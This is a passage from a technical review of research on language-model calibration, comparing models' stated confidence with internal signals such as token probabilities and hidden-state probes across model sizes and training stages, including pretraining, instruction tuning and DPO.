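| Transformer Circuits Thread | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Whether it knew about a person | Start of the reply | Answer or apology |
| Ji and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, 7–70B | A fact it might not know | End of the question | Hedging and abstention |

The timing of the confidence measurement matters a good deal, as it did for Gemma, whose stored confidence appears only after the answer. Miao and Ungar's models rated problems they hadn't solved yet, so the two probes might align better if the models rated finished solutions.

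The type of output probably also matters. Mazzaccara and colleagues' features strongly affected wording and partly affected abstention, and Ji and colleagues' direction affected both. Neither study shows much about numeric ratings. Miao and Ungar found a direction that affects those ratings but didn't test its effect on hedging. The three types of output may depend on separate mechanisms, or they may share an earlier signal that later layers turn into words, refusals or numbers in different ways.

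Researchers could test this by computing all these directions in a single model, from the same questions and at the same position after the answer. They could then steer with each direction, record its effect on every output, and compare AUROCs before and after. If steering with the hedging direction also changed numeric ratings, and changed them more on questions the model got wrong, that would be evidence for a shared signal. If each direction changed only its own output, and by the same amount on every question, the directions would look more like controls for tone.

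## Comparisons across model sizes

In early tests, larger models expressed their uncertainty better in their output probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. The larger models' probabilities for multiple-choice options were better calibrated. Larger models were also better at judging whether their own answers were true, which was again measured from output probabilities. The evidence on stated confidence is much less encouraging.

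### Thirty models, question by question

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison in the study where they called stated confidence a lossy channel. They tested 16 base and 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All but one have between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The exception, Mixtral 8x7B, has about 47 billion but uses only about 13 billion for any one token.

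In eight of the ten tasks, the model chose from a list of options and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers used the output probability of the chosen option as the internal measure of confidence. They correlated this probability with the model's rating across up to 200 questions in each task.

The average correlation between stated confidence and output probability was 0.135. A straight-line relationship that weak would explain less than 2% of the variation in stated confidence. But individual results varied widely. For the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation on one word-reasoning task was 0.82 with one prompt and 0.44 with another. On a cause-and-effect task, it was slightly negative with one of the prompts.

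The link looks much stronger when each measure is averaged over questions. Zhang and colleagues did this for every combination of task, model and prompt, and found a correlation of 0.48 between the averages. Much of this correlation seems to come from instruction-tuned models scoring higher than base models on both measures. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models.

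The question-level correlation tended to rise with size in base models but stayed flat or fell in instruction-tuned ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute both trends to narrow ranges of scores. Small base models mostly gave ratings around 8 or 10, which left little room to distinguish questions, while larger base models used more of the scale. In large instruction-tuned models, the narrow range was in the output probabilities, most of which were close to 1.

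The lower correlation in large instruction-tuned models may arise only because their output probabilities vary too little for this test, so it doesn't show that they are worse at reporting their uncertainty. Suppose a model's stated confidence is its output probability plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 (invented numbers). If the output probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between stated confidence and output probability is 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.89. If a larger model reports in exactly the same way but its probabilities have a standard deviation of only 0.02, the correlation is about 0.20. A probe might still find differences in the larger model's hidden states.

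The narrow range of ratings also doesn't seem to explain the whole effect of size. The researchers fitted a regression to 363 combinations of model, task and prompt. A wider spread of ratings and a larger model each predicted a higher correlation, with equal standardized coefficients (0.194). A wider spread also predicted a larger average distance between stated confidence and output probability, so ratings that use more of the scale can be more informative even when they are further from the model's probabilities.

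A new version of a model can matter as much as a change in size. The average correlation rose from 0.057 to 0.126 between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but fell from 0.340 to 0.218 between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The standard deviation of the ratings also fell between the 14B base models of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, from 1.23 to 0.71 points.

Zhang and colleagues also compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions. The average correlation was slightly higher in the instruction-tuned models (0.172 against 0.118), but the difference could be due to chance. The instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191.

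The other two tasks had open-ended answers, so the researchers sampled five answers to each question from ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models and compared stated confidence with semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, the correlations averaged 0.40 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.19 for the base models. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, they averaged 0.08 and −0.03. Larger models had no obvious advantage. The smallest instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest correlation on TriviaQA (0.59), compared with 0.33 for Mixtral.

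The low correlations in base models may partly be an effect of the prompt. The worked examples for these two tasks had random confidence scores, unrelated to the answers, and a base model continues the patterns in its input.

### Example scores, praise and nonsense

For the multiple-choice tasks, Zhang and colleagues searched for the best confidence scores to put in the base models' two worked examples. Accuracy and correlation tended to be highest when the two scores were close but not identical, such as 5 and 6. Identical scores led the models to give nearly the same rating every time, and a very high example score pushed ratings towards 8 to 10. The researchers used the best settings in their main experiments, so they got the average of 0.135 after some tuning of the prompt. The search had included three of the eight tasks.

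They also tested whether the tone of a conversation affects confidence. Before the task, they added criticism, praise or an irrelevant remark such as "Square circles can run faster than triangles." A separate test added an instruction to report the softmax probabilities from the final layer. These are the averages for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Addition to the prompt | Average stated confidence | Correlation with output probability |
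|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to report probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

Praise, criticism and nonsense all raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the output probabilities. Oddly, criticism made models sound more confident, and nonsense had about the same effect on their ratings. Perhaps almost any extra text disturbs the ratings, and praise adds a little more. The instruction to report probabilities made no significant difference to either measure.

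Even a weak signal can be useful when a system combines many answers. The researchers sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by a three-level confidence rating raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%.

### Higher accuracy under a fixed rating

A model's calibration can improve without any change in how it rates its confidence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) found this in eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both datasets.

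These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family. For comparison, the fifth column gives the ECE of an imaginary model that has the same accuracy but always states 90% confidence:

| Dataset | Size | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 90% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| ARC | 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.492 |
| ARC | 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.150 | 0.554 |
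| ARC | 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.579 |
| ARC | 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.655 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.5B | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.676 | 0.477 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.5B | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.471 | 0.495 |
| TruthfulQA | 3B | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.310 | 0.537 |
| TruthfulQA | 7B | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.208 | 0.581 |
| TruthfulQA | 14B | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.115 | 0.629 |

The imaginary model's ECE falls in almost the same way as the real model's. Most of the apparent improvement in calibration comes from accuracy rising towards a fixed level of confidence, as Shen concludes. Much of this improvement would disappear on a harder test. The 14B model is nearly calibrated on ARC, but its ECE on TruthfulQA is more than five times as high.

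AUROC improved with size in this family, from about chance to 0.63–0.66, so the ratings of the largest models contain some information about individual answers. The other families showed less improvement. Across the three Llama models, AUROC on ARC rose only from 0.531 to 0.538. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC on them was 0.509.

Shen also tested whether these ratings could be used to decide when a model should hand a question to a person. Shen used 200 labelled questions to look for a confidence threshold above which the error rate would almost certainly be below 20%, and found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, all involving the 7B and 14B Qwen models. On ARC, the 14B model could answer 99.8% of the questions, because it was accurate enough to need almost no filtering. On TruthfulQA, it could answer only 43.6%, with an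 error rate of 14.2% on those questions, compared with 21.5% overall. This was the only case in which filtering by stated confidence made much difference.

Other studies also find uneven effects of size. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared larger and smaller models from the same families on questions about medical images. Calibration improved with size in 8 of 15 comparisons and got worse in 7. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how well confidence estimates hold up when the wording changes, and found a mild improvement with size that varied between models and methods. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), models checked their own answers. A 7B Qwen model did this better than a 1.5B one, but across all the models, performance did not improve steadily with size.

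### Equal accuracy and the signal inside

Because accuracy affects calibration so strongly, a fair comparison of model sizes should hold accuracy constant. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tried this in an appendix to *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Microsoft's Phi-4 (14B) on difficult science and math questions. They kept only the questions that all three models got right (780) or all three got wrong (656), so every model had an accuracy of 54.3%.

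On these questions, the Brier score got worse with each increase in size. The researchers conclude that larger models tend to be worse calibrated when accuracy is equal. But the scores are for probes of hidden states, not for stated confidence, and the three models come from three different companies. The filter also removed every question on which the models disagreed, and a good estimate of uncertainty probably matters most for those questions.

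A simpler explanation is that the larger models' probes had fewer mistakes to learn from. Hager and colleagues trained the probes on easy questions that every model answered with over 90% accuracy. On a separate set of easy questions, accuracy was 92.9% for the 8B model, 97.1% for the 12B and 97.9% for the 14B. A probe trained on almost no wrong answers tends to predict success everywhere, including on hard questions that the model gets wrong.

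The rest of their experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained other probes on impaired versions of the models, which made more mistakes. They impaired the models either by switching off parts of the network at random or by making the model unlearn some of the easy material. When they applied the new probes to the original models, the Brier score no longer rose consistently with size. The trend therefore seems to come mostly from how the first probes were trained, and is weak evidence that larger models have a worse internal signal.

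Other probe studies disagree about size, partly because they measure different things. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) trained probes to separate questions a model knew from those it had failed on all eight attempts. The best AUROC fell with model size, from 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B. Question length and subject popularity each predicted the labels only slightly better than chance, so they don't explain the probes' success. But each model had its own sets of known and unknown questions, and the larger model's probe may have had a harder set to separate. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) found that its probes' calibration improved steadily with model size on math problems. Both results could be true, since a probe can become better calibrated while getting worse at ranking.

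*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the internal signal with stated confidence at two model sizes. Versions of Qwen2-VL identified the food in 100 photographs, each shown in its original form and with 18 kinds and degrees of damage, such as blur or poor lighting. The internal signal was the average probability of the tokens in the answer. Two of the versions were quantized, which means they stored their parameters less precisely to save memory.

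| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, full precision | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 2B, quantized | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 7B, quantized | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Ferdous concludes from the two quantized models that the gap between a model's internal signal and its stated confidence widens with size, but the full-precision 2B model has the largest gap of the three. Quantization had damaged the internal signal of the quantized 2B model, which made its gap look small. It also gave a usable confidence score only 64% of the time, compared with 100% for the 7B model, so the two AUROCs for stated confidence cover different sets of answers. Stated confidence was far less informative than token probability in all three models, which is a firmer result.

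### How many readings a model can answer

With ambiguous questions, size also affects how much ambiguity a model can express. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film has just one possible answer, so it may reply confidently without hiding any doubt.

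They call the full set of valid answers "world ambiguity" and the part a model can produce "model ambiguity". To measure model ambiguity, they took ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, gave the model a clarified version for each reading, and checked whether it reliably returned the right answer. If the model could name each actor when told which film was meant, its model ambiguity for this question would be 2.

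The models tested were Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. Larger models could answer more of the readings, and the number they could answer followed the true number of readings more closely. Even the strongest model fell well short of the full set on average. Only the Qwen pair is a direct comparison of size, because OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models and GPT-5.5 may differ from GPT-5.4 mini in other ways.

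Larger models were also better at listing the answers they knew. On 100 carefully checked questions, Tang and colleagues asked each model once for all the plausible answers and compared the list with the set it could produce when given clarified questions. They also tried sampling 50 separate answers to the original question:

| Model | F1, one request for a list | F1, 50 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
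| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.4 | 43.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.5 | 61.8 |

Repeated sampling recovered more knowledge of alternative answers than a direct request did in the smaller models, but the direct request worked better in the GPT models. A strong model's ordinary answers can therefore understate its knowledge of alternatives. This makes the scarcity of clarifying questions that Su and Cardie observed harder to excuse in large models, which more often have several answers to choose from.

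Tang and colleagues acknowledge that model ambiguity leaves out readings that a model recognizes but can't answer. For example, a model might know that there are several Jungle Book films but remember the cast of only one. Under their proposed rule, it should answer without asking which film the user means, because it has only one answer available. A clarifying question would be more helpful to a user who meant a different film.

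### The cost of learning several possible answers

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) offers a reason why small models might represent alternatives poorly. "Ambiguity" here means that many different tokens could plausibly come next, as when "mat", "floor" or "couch" could follow "The cat sat on the". This differs from the ambiguity of a question with several meanings, but the two overlap when a model is about to name one of several actors.

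Their argument concerns the readout, which turns hidden states into scores for each token. Suppose the hidden state has h entries, the vocabulary has d tokens, and the readout has to learn n contexts. In each context, k tokens are equally likely to come next and all others are impossible. A simple learning rule builds the readout by adding up one association for each context:

W = β Σ zᵢ eᵢᵀ

Here eᵢ is the hidden state for context i, zᵢ is a list of target scores in which the k correct tokens are one point above the rest, and β sets the overall scale. When the model meets context i again, the readout returns the right scores plus interference from all the other contexts it has stored. Before scaling by β, this interference has a variance of about nk / (hd). It grows with k because every stored context raises the scores of k tokens, so more of them collide. The right tokens stand out only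 while the interference is small compared with the one-point gap, which limits the number of contexts to

n ∝ hd / k

A readout that could store a million contexts with one possible next token each could store only about 250,000 with four each. The rule is simpler than real training, but Zucchet and colleagues also prove that no readout of this kind can do much better as the number of possible next tokens grows.

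They derive three further costs:

- **Length of the hidden state.** To represent every possible set of k equally likely tokens exactly, h has to be at least 2k. Modern models have thousands of entries, so this is no obstacle to representing the three actresses who played Annie.
- **Training time.** Each correct token appears in only one out of k examples, so at first the gap between correct and incorrect tokens grows at a rate of 1/k. Much later, the remaining error is about k(d − k) / (td) after training time t, which is still roughly proportional to k when k is small compared with d.
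- **Noise.** Training text shows one next token at a time, never the whole distribution. In the simplified theory, this leaves a permanent error of (k − 1) / (4k), which is zero for a single possible token and approaches 1/4 as k grows.

The researchers first tested the theory on a small transformer with 4 million parameters. They generated its training text from a table that gave the probability of each word given the previous two, so they knew the correct distribution exactly. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the model made larger errors when more words could come next. It typically gave some probability to words that could never come next.

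More parameters or longer training reduced errors by about the same amount in predictable and unpredictable contexts. Larger hidden states, and training on the full next-word distribution instead of one sampled word, helped mainly in unpredictable contexts. Adding parameters therefore improves how well a model predicts the alternative next words, but no more than it improves the model's predictions in general.

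Nobody knows the correct distribution for real text, so the researchers used the predictions of OLMo-2 13B, an open base model, as a substitute. The predictions of OLMo-2 1B differed more from those of the 13B model where the larger model spread probability over more tokens, even after the researchers controlled for how common similar contexts were. This fits the theory, but the larger model should have the same weakness, and the predictions of two flawed models could differ most on unpredictable text even if neither is close to the correct distribution.

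The theory also predicts too much uncertainty, whereas users usually notice overconfidence. In the small transformer, errors made the output probabilities too spread out. The curse of ambiguity may help explain why small models represent the alternatives imprecisely, but not why they choose one and state 95% confidence in it.

### Frontier models and the limits of outside tests

Most of the evidence about hidden states comes from models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A few studies examined Gemma models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, Qwen3 32B, and Llama models with 70 billion. Sarfati and colleagues probed GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 106 billion parameters but uses only about 12 billion for each token. Anthropic's researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is not public. The evidence on newer commercial models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 comes from their outputs.

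*ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the stated confidence of many commercial models, most of which have since been replaced by newer versions. In this selection, the last column gives the Brier score that a model would get by always stating its own average accuracy, so a lower score than that means the ratings carried some information about individual answers:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant rating |
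|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |

The GPT-5 models beat the constant rating by 0.062, 0.070 and 0.075, from the largest to the smallest. The full model's better Brier score therefore seems to come from higher accuracy rather than more informative ratings. The comparison is rough, because the results apparently cover 577 responses from GPT-5 but only 488 from Nano, which may have failed to give a usable reply to some of the harder questions. The smaller Gemini model, Flash-Lite, did far worse than the larger one. Its ratings were so inflated that a constant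 rating would have beaten them easily.

Rising accuracy can't fully explain better calibration at the frontier. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, while ECE fell by half and the Brier score dropped by almost a third. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of either model, but a change in training seems a more likely cause than a change in size.

Some later models still give high confidence ratings to nearly all their answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six companies to answer questions as agents and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all of its answers between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. Researchers without access to GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden states cannot tell whether those states separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

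## Comparisons across stages of training

Some developers publish a copy of a model from each stage of its training. Because the copies have the same architecture and share most of their training history, researchers can isolate the effect of a stage more easily than the effect of size. The effect of a stage depends greatly on whether uncertainty is measured from the model's sampled answers or from its words. After pretraining, the spread of the sampled answers is often well calibrated, but the words express almost no doubt. Post-training teaches the model to state its confidence, but often makes the spread of its answers a less reliable measure of uncertainty.

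### Why predicting text should calibrate sampled answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models can be calibrated about the meaning of their answers without being trained for it. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The share of samples in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence, and the model is right if that group matches the reference answer. The model is calibrated if its semantic confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time.

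Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some set of questions the model gives its favorite answer 70% of the time, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this choice is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model scaled down every wording of its favorite answer until the group's share was 60%, this would fall to

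−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673

The correction would not change the rest of the loss, because it keeps the relative odds of "Paris" and "It's Paris" the same. It would therefore be easy to lower the loss of a model that is overconfident in this way.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any correction that is easy for the model to learn, though only weaker versions of this assumption have been proved. The right correction depends on the model's confidence. For example, questions on which it is 70% confident may need an adjustment even if those at 90% don't. Because the model writes one token at a time, it has to start adjusting at the first word. The correction is therefore easy only if the model already has a rough idea of how its own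 answers would be distributed, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

This forecast would be an internal signal available at the end of the question. When a user asks a model how sure it is, the model's reply may depend on a different signal, since Gemma's ratings of its trivia answers relied mainly on information at a position just after the answer.

The argument applies only to questions that resemble the training text, and the researchers expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. A model that matches the text will be confidently wrong when many people have written the same false claim.

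### Fifty answers per question

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It doesn't predict this for models trained on preferences or rewards, because that training doesn't minimize the cross-entropy loss. It also doesn't predict this for base models that reason step by step before answering, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance.

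The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Every prompt contained five worked examples. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration error had no visible relationship with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale. In Kadavath and colleagues' early multiple-choice results, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated.

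Models of every size may be calibrated without being equally useful. A weak model whose samples vary equally on every question could be calibrated, like Channel C in the twenty-question example, but that variation wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a copy trained on worked examples, and a copy that had then also received direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the one that people or another model preferred. The copy trained only on worked examples was still fairly well calibrated, but the DPO copy was not. The theory predicts this pattern because training on worked examples uses the cross-entropy loss, though the comparison covers only one lineage.

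Reasoning made base models underconfident on the math problems, a less expected form of miscalibration. The most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave that answer. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the rest reach various wrong ones, semantic confidence is 60%, even though a majority vote gets the question right.

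The researchers also tested the proposed cause by adding a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models and training them to predict, from a math question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. The better a model could learn this for a given style of answer, the better calibrated it tended to be in that style. This is a correlation across a few sizes of one model family, but is more informative than the calibration results alone because it links calibration to something the model can compute before it answers.

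### Polite doubt in Classical Chinese

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a base model with 318 million parameters from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of imperial China. The model had no post-training, so it could have learned to write about its own ignorance only from predicting text.

The study's internal measure was the perplexity of the prompt, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 31 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely ones. The study used three sets of 92 prompts. The first set was about real events, and the second was about invented ones, such as an order for the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. The third put a real person in an invented scene, such as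 the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the mixed ones.

To measure expressed doubt, the researchers sampled 30 to 50 continuations per prompt and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". These appeared in 8.3% of continuations for familiar questions and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what a reader would want. This happened because officials in the training texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in detail, so the model had learned the phrase as a courtesy used in familiar kinds of exchange.

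During training, the ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while the share of unfamiliar questions on which the model expressed doubt varied between about 2% and 8% with no trend. The researchers emphasize this contrast, but they tracked the ratio on only three prompts per group, too few for even the finished model's gap to be statistically significant. The 92-prompt result is solid, but it covers only the finished model.

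Perplexity is also a rough proxy for uncertainty about an answer, because it measures how surprising the user's text is. "The art of flying" would be an odd phrase in any context. Complete prompts about real events appeared in the corpus at most once, but one of them contains a phrase that appeared 40 times. Some of the gap may therefore reflect familiar wording more than knowledge of history.

Tests on OpenAI's GPT-2 models gave similar results. The perplexity ratio rose from 1.70 in the smallest model to 2.51 in the largest, which has 1.56 billion parameters, and none of the models expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions than about familiar ones. The test used only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, so it could have missed a modest difference, but not a strong tendency to admit ignorance.

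Pretraining probably doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is uncertain. The cross-entropy loss rewards "I don't know" only where a writer would have written it, and people mostly don't write about things they don't know. Given the prompt "The population of Mars is approximately", the largest GPT-2 continued with "6.6 billion people", and a person who began a sentence that way would also go on to give a number. Sampling fifty continuations of the same prompt would probably produce many different numbers, and semantic confidence measures that spread. A base model's sampled answers can therefore show uncertainty even when none of them states it.

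Chen and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training, for example on human preferences, to express doubt. They didn't test this by post-training their model, and post-training has had mixed results in getting models to express doubt.

### Confident errors after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions, 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Each model gave its most probable answer, and the researchers measured the confidence of each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 as confident errors.

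The base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the instruction-tuned models between 560 and 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase depending on the model. Part of the increase arose because post-training pushed more answers of every kind, including right ones, over the confidence threshold. The share of confident answers that were right is therefore a fairer comparison. By the paper's counts, it was 96–97% in the base models, as it should be at that level of confidence, and 74–90% in the instruction-tuned models.

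The direction of this result is more dependable than its size, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one count and from 92 to 924 in another. Post-training lowers accuracy in one set of results and raises it in another.

The researchers also followed a version of Llama 3.1 8B called Tülu 3 through every stage of its post-training. Its answers were about three tokens long at each stage, so their average probabilities are comparable. The last column follows from the other two:

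| After this stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.49% | 0.28% | 96% |
| Worked examples | 13.25% | 1.16% | 92% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 21.29% | 2.79% | 88% |
| Rewards for checkably correct replies | 24.62% | 3.83% | 87% |

Here calibration starts to decline with training on worked examples, whereas the Mistral model in the Apple study was fairly well calibrated after that training. One study measures the probability of a single answer's tokens, and the other measures the agreement among 50 answers. Although training on worked examples uses the same loss as pretraining, it calibrates a model to the examples, which may look nothing like trivia questions.

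Some of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat format and not from the model's new parameters. Huang and colleagues removed the special markers that normally surround a user's message and gave instruction-tuned models a bare question to complete. They conclude that the parameters account for most of the effect. Their counts suggest otherwise for two of the three models:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, bare prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format | Share of the increase present without chat format |
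|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |

A developer who wants informative token probabilities could apparently recover some of them by changing the prompt. One could still attribute the whole effect to training, since the models learned to respond to the chat format during post-training.

They attribute the effect of DPO to its loss having no natural stopping point. The loss for a pair is −ln σ(m), where σ is the sigmoid function and m is a scaled measure of how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred reply. The loss keeps falling as m grows, from 0.313 at m = 1 to 0.049 at m = 3 and 0.007 at m = 5. With cross-entropy loss, by contrast, if an answer follows a question 60% of the time in the training text, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 60%.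 DPO would also have a finite optimum if the data recorded raters disagreeing about the same pair, but if a pair appears only with one winner, the loss pushes m higher for as long as training continues.

In a test of this mechanism on an instruction-tuned Mistral model, confident errors rose from 1,615 to a peak of 2,409 at the eighth of ten passes over the same 3,000 preference pairs. With the margin capped, the count never exceeded 1,615. The mechanism therefore seems real, but the first pass without a cap added only about 15 errors, so an ordinary short run of DPO on this amount of data adds few confident errors by itself.

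### Probes before and after preference training

Probes can test whether post-training erases the difference between knowing and guessing, because they would get worse if it did. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of Mistral 7B to separate 2,000 confident right answers from 2,000 confident errors. Across four layers, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.81 in the model they label as the base and from 0.74 to 0.80 after ten passes of DPO. The hidden states kept the information that separated these answers, even though DPO distorted the model's output confidence.

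This doesn't prove that the signal survives post-training as a whole. The base version of Mistral 7B made fewer than 100 confident errors, so the 2,000 used here can't all have come from it. Either the probes were run on another model's answers, or the "base" was already instruction-tuned. The second is quite possible, because the paper elsewhere uses "unaligned base" for Mistral's instruction-tuned release. In that case, the experiment shows that extra DPO leaves the signal intact, but it doesn't test the earlier steps from base model to assistant.

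The probes may also be detecting the kind of question. In one of the paper's breakdowns, 72% of the instruction-tuned Mistral's confident errors came from PopQA, compared with 50% of its confident correct answers. On that mix, a probe that detected only a question's source dataset would reach an AUROC of 0.61. The dataset alone can't account for an AUROC of 0.80, but the popularity of the person or place in the question might also contribute.

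The model's outputs separated confident right answers from confident errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.66 for token probability, 0.69 for the entropy of the next-token distribution and 0.54 for agreement among ten samples. When resampled after a confident error, the model repeated the same wrong name 68% of the time. The gap between these scores and the probes' is evidence of information that the outputs lack, but the test favors the probes because the researchers chose only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. This removed most of the variation that could have made token probability informative.

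Oddly, the main text of the paper says that confident errors show "no early warning signal" inside the model. That conclusion comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the hidden states of earlier layers and so shows only what those states would make the model write. A probe can draw on parts of the hidden state that do not affect the readout. Neither method found the right answer. Its first token rarely ranked near the top on obscure questions, so these models may have contained some signal that an answer was doubtful without containing a better one.

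### A further round of preference training on a 70B Llama

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Nemotron, a variant that Nvidia trained further on human preferences. They sampled 16 answers per question and used the share that agreed as the confidence score. Nemotron was slightly better calibrated, with a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.325, compared with 0.365 for the Llama model. But its AUROC was 0.498, compared with 0.591 for Llama, so agreement among Nemotron's answers no longer helped predict which were right.

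The researchers conclude that preference training favors confident outputs at the expense of accurate uncertainty. Their result is an example of calibration and discrimination moving in opposite directions, but it is weak evidence about preference training in general. They describe the comparison model as Llama 3.1 70B, yet its scores are identical to those their appendix gives for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison model was therefore probably already an assistant, and it may be a different version from the one that Nvidia trained further.

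The sample was also small, with 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. If we assume that about 40 answers were right, each AUROC would have a standard error of roughly 0.05, so a drop of 0.09 could easily be due to chance. The first model's discrimination was also already poor.

### Stated confidence in 2023 and since

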